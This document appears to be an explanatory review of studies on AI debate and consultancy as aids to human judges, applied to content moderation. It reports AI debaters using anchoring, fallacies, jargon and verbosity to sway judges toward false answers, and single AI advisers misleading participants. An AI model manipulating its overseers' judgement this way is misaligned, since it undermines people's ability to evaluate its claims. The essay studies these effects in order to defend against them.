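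Discussion among models could also reduce accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate. Copies in the minority changed their answers over half the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Discussion helped seven-member panels drawn from a mix of five models, but the members also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which difference mattered. For moderation, both results support collecting separate verdicts before letting identical models talk to each other.

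### Judges with firm views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have much stronger opinions than on whether supersonic aircraft once had a market. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus ("mainstream") and 34 who doubted that consensus ("sceptical"). These participants judged whether claims were true, for example, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

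Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, one arguing for "true" and the other for "false". They cited sources supplied by the researchers, and the participant could question both copies. In the consultancy condition, one copy defended a randomly assigned answer. Participants gave an answer and a confidence score before and after each session. Sessions took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 of each kind.

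| Participants | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream participants benefited most from debate, with accuracy 15.2 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. Among sceptical participants, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant either. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The mainstream group's advantage was larger mainly because consultancy made that group less accurate.

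A single adviser often misled the mainstream participants. In the 76 consultancies where they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer 39.5% of the time. Sceptical participants in the same position kept it 60.9% of the time. Perhaps people who accept the scientific consensus are also more inclined to trust an adviser that cites scientific papers, though the study did not test this. Adding an opposing adviser gave mainstream participants some protection, as they switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

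Debate also made participants' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% confident and wrong scores 0.81, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after a consultancy participants would have scored better by always saying 50%.

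Participants' general views on COVID-19 did little to predict how they would judge a particular claim. Before any argument, the sceptical participants were right on about 61% of the claims and the mainstream participants on about 64%. The study therefore shows that debate helped people with different opinions, but not that it overcame strong prejudices about the claims themselves. In the published version, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage over consultancy at 4 to 10 points.

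Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o descriptions of the participants, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and asked it to judge the claims as these people would. After a debate, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the description and 77.3% if they didn't. The participants themselves scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a description scored 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues see promise in such judges for overseeing AI systems, but the judges often disagreed with the people they were imitating. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the participant 66.1% of the time with the description and 67.9% without it, so a platform could not use such judges to predict how its moderators would respond to a transcript.

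### When the judge knows the AI's answer

The consultants in these two studies defended the wrong answer about half the time, far more often than a usable moderation system would. A moderator also usually knows the system's verdict, if only because the system flagged the post. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position. They told participants that the AI system was usually but not always correct, and chose questions so that it was right on 75% of them.

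In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half also read an argument for each of the two possible answers before the conversation. The two arguments amount to a double consultancy, like ExplainHM's pair of rationales. Recchia and colleagues also varied whether participants knew about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference.

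Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but always accepting the model's answer would have given 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. The planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments. An unplanned analysis found that they clearly helped when the model's answer was wrong, without a comparable loss when it was right, but this result needs to be replicated. If it holds, two opposed rationales could help protect a moderator against the system's errors, even if the average gain is small.

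However, the arguments made confidence less realistic. The Brier score was 0.376 with them and 0.329 without them, the opposite of the COVID-19 study. The two studies probably differ because the single adviser in the comparison condition was right three times out of four here, but only half the time in the COVID-19 study.

The second study gave people web access and more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. The list did not improve average accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

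After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Confidence rose even among later participants, who received $15 for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe information that supports what one already thinks. A participant who found that three of the explanation's claims were true might have trusted its conclusion without checking the fourth.

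That is plausible, but the study cannot separate this bias from the difficulty of the questions. Ten other people answered them by searching the web without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Their scores ranged from 50% to almost 90%, and two of them beat everyone in the main study. Some questions may have misled people who researched them carefully, whether or not they had seen GPT-4's answer. Researchers could isolate the effect of the bias by having people check the same wrong answers with and without knowing that the AI had chosen them.

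Recchia and colleagues warn of "implicit consultancy", in which knowing or guessing what the model would say influences a judge before any debate begins. Moderation systems create this condition when they show the verdict above the arguments. If a moderator reads "harmful, 92%" and then two rationales about a post, the case for "harmless" starts at a disadvantage.

### Detective stories and four rhetorical styles

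A moderator with no opinion on a post may still respond to the way a debater writes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a Brown University study, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with four detective stories, each with a known culprit. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had read the story, but the human judges had not.

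The researchers had one debater use one of four styles designed to exploit a weakness in human judgement:

- *Anchoring* moves information so that an early impression shapes how readers judge what follows.
- *Fallacies* are errors of reasoning, such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones.
- *Jargon* replaces ordinary words with technical or legal language.
- *Verbosity* makes the case longer.

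Suppose a cake disappears from a village fair. The baker's assistant took it, and a rival baker is innocent. In the ordinary debate, the model accusing the rival writes, "He was near the tent at noon and had icing on his sleeve." In the jargon version, it presents the same evidence by writing, "His proximity to the locus at the material time, together with trace residue on his garment, establishes opportunity and a physical nexus." In another version, only the model accusing the assistant uses jargon. If each side wins more often when it uses jargon, then jargon influences readers whether or not the side using it is right.

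For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. They applied each of four styles to the true side and to the false side, and made two versions of each combination. Each of 369 participants read one of the 68 debates and decided who was guilty, with a small bonus for being right.

The researchers calculated the effect as

Δ = ½ (P₁ − P₂)

where P₁ is the probability that a participant chooses the first speaker's suspect when the first speaker uses the style, and P₂ is the same probability when the second speaker uses it. The result was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the raw figures, participants chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when that speaker used a style and 50% of the time when the opponent did. Giving the style to the other side therefore changed the outcome in about 17 cases out of 100,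 twice the headline figure.

| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a significant effect, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports an effect of the four styles together, but a designer can't tell from it which one to guard against. The verbose style also included an extra supporting reason, so part of its effect may come from a better argument.

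### What the detective study leaves open

The 8.6 points were measured on debates in which the style had already worked on a model. Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the style and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. Styles chosen without this filter might have less effect on people. A debater trained to win could have a larger effect, because training would reinforce whatever styles worked.

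The opponent also couldn't respond to the style, because when the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's as they were in the ordinary debate. If the model accusing the rival baker committed a fallacy, the model accusing the assistant couldn't point it out. A live debate might have reduced the effect of the fallacies.

Every participant read a debate, so the study cannot show that debate is worse than reading only the story or only one side's case. The same jargon might influence people more when nobody argues against it. The results do show that style still has some influence when people read an opposing case.

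Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the first pair may have been easier. Running each story in both orders would show whether order had an effect.

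Recognising the style may offer some protection. The 88 participants who correctly said which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, participants answered this question after giving their verdict, and people may be more likely to call an argument manipulative once they have rejected it. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Attention to evidence may have helped them, or the stories with clear physical evidence may have been easier to solve.

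### What may carry over to moderators

The participants in these four studies were not moderators at work, so we can only infer how the results apply to moderation. The most obvious difference is time. The science debates were up to 600 words long. Reading one that long for each post would take a minute and a half even at 400 words a minute, the speed above which Liu and colleagues excluded participants for reading too fast. A moderator with a long queue would probably skim, and someone skimming may rely more on length, tone and the first argument than someone paid to read one debate carefully. For routine posts, one short argument for each side is more realistic, and full debates could be kept for appeals and difficult cases.

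The benefit of debate for people with opposing views on COVID-19 is encouraging, but those debates were about facts. A debate could help a moderator who dislikes immigrants, or one who sees prejudice everywhere, find out whether the family at number 12 comes from abroad. It is less likely to make them agree on whether a mild joke about the family is demeaning. Such questions may have no correct answer that could show which moderator had been misled. A platform could measure whether debates make moderators agree more often, but more agreement might only mean that one side's debater writes better.

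Moderators also have few chances to learn which arguments mislead them. Liu and colleagues gave participants a practice case with immediate feedback, but a moderator may hear about a mistake only if a user appeals, and the appeal may itself depend on a disputed judgement. Moderators could get some practice from posts with a factual answer, such as whether a quotation is genuine, though skill at checking quotations may not help them judge jokes.

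Asking moderators for a provisional verdict before they see the system's verdict or the arguments would reduce implicit consultancy and help with the question of faithfulness. In the COVID-19 study, participants changed their answer in about a quarter of the debates. In the rest, they kept the answer they had given before reading, so the debate cannot have been their original reason for it, though it may have made them more or less sure. A platform that recorded both verdicts would know when it could honestly tell a user that an argument had changed the moderator's mind. Because the extra step takes time, the platform might use it only on a sample of posts.

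A designer can easily limit some effects of style by setting the same maximum length for both sides, requiring plain language and varying which side comes first. To test whether style still affects decisions, the platform could rewrite one side's argument on a set of test posts without changing its evidence, and give the two versions to different moderators. The debater arguing that the post about the bins is harmful might write "this implies that foreigners are dirty" in one version and "this utterance instantiates a xenophobic hygiene trope" in the other. If moderators who read the second version remove the post more often, the wording has influenced their decisions, which should depend on the post.
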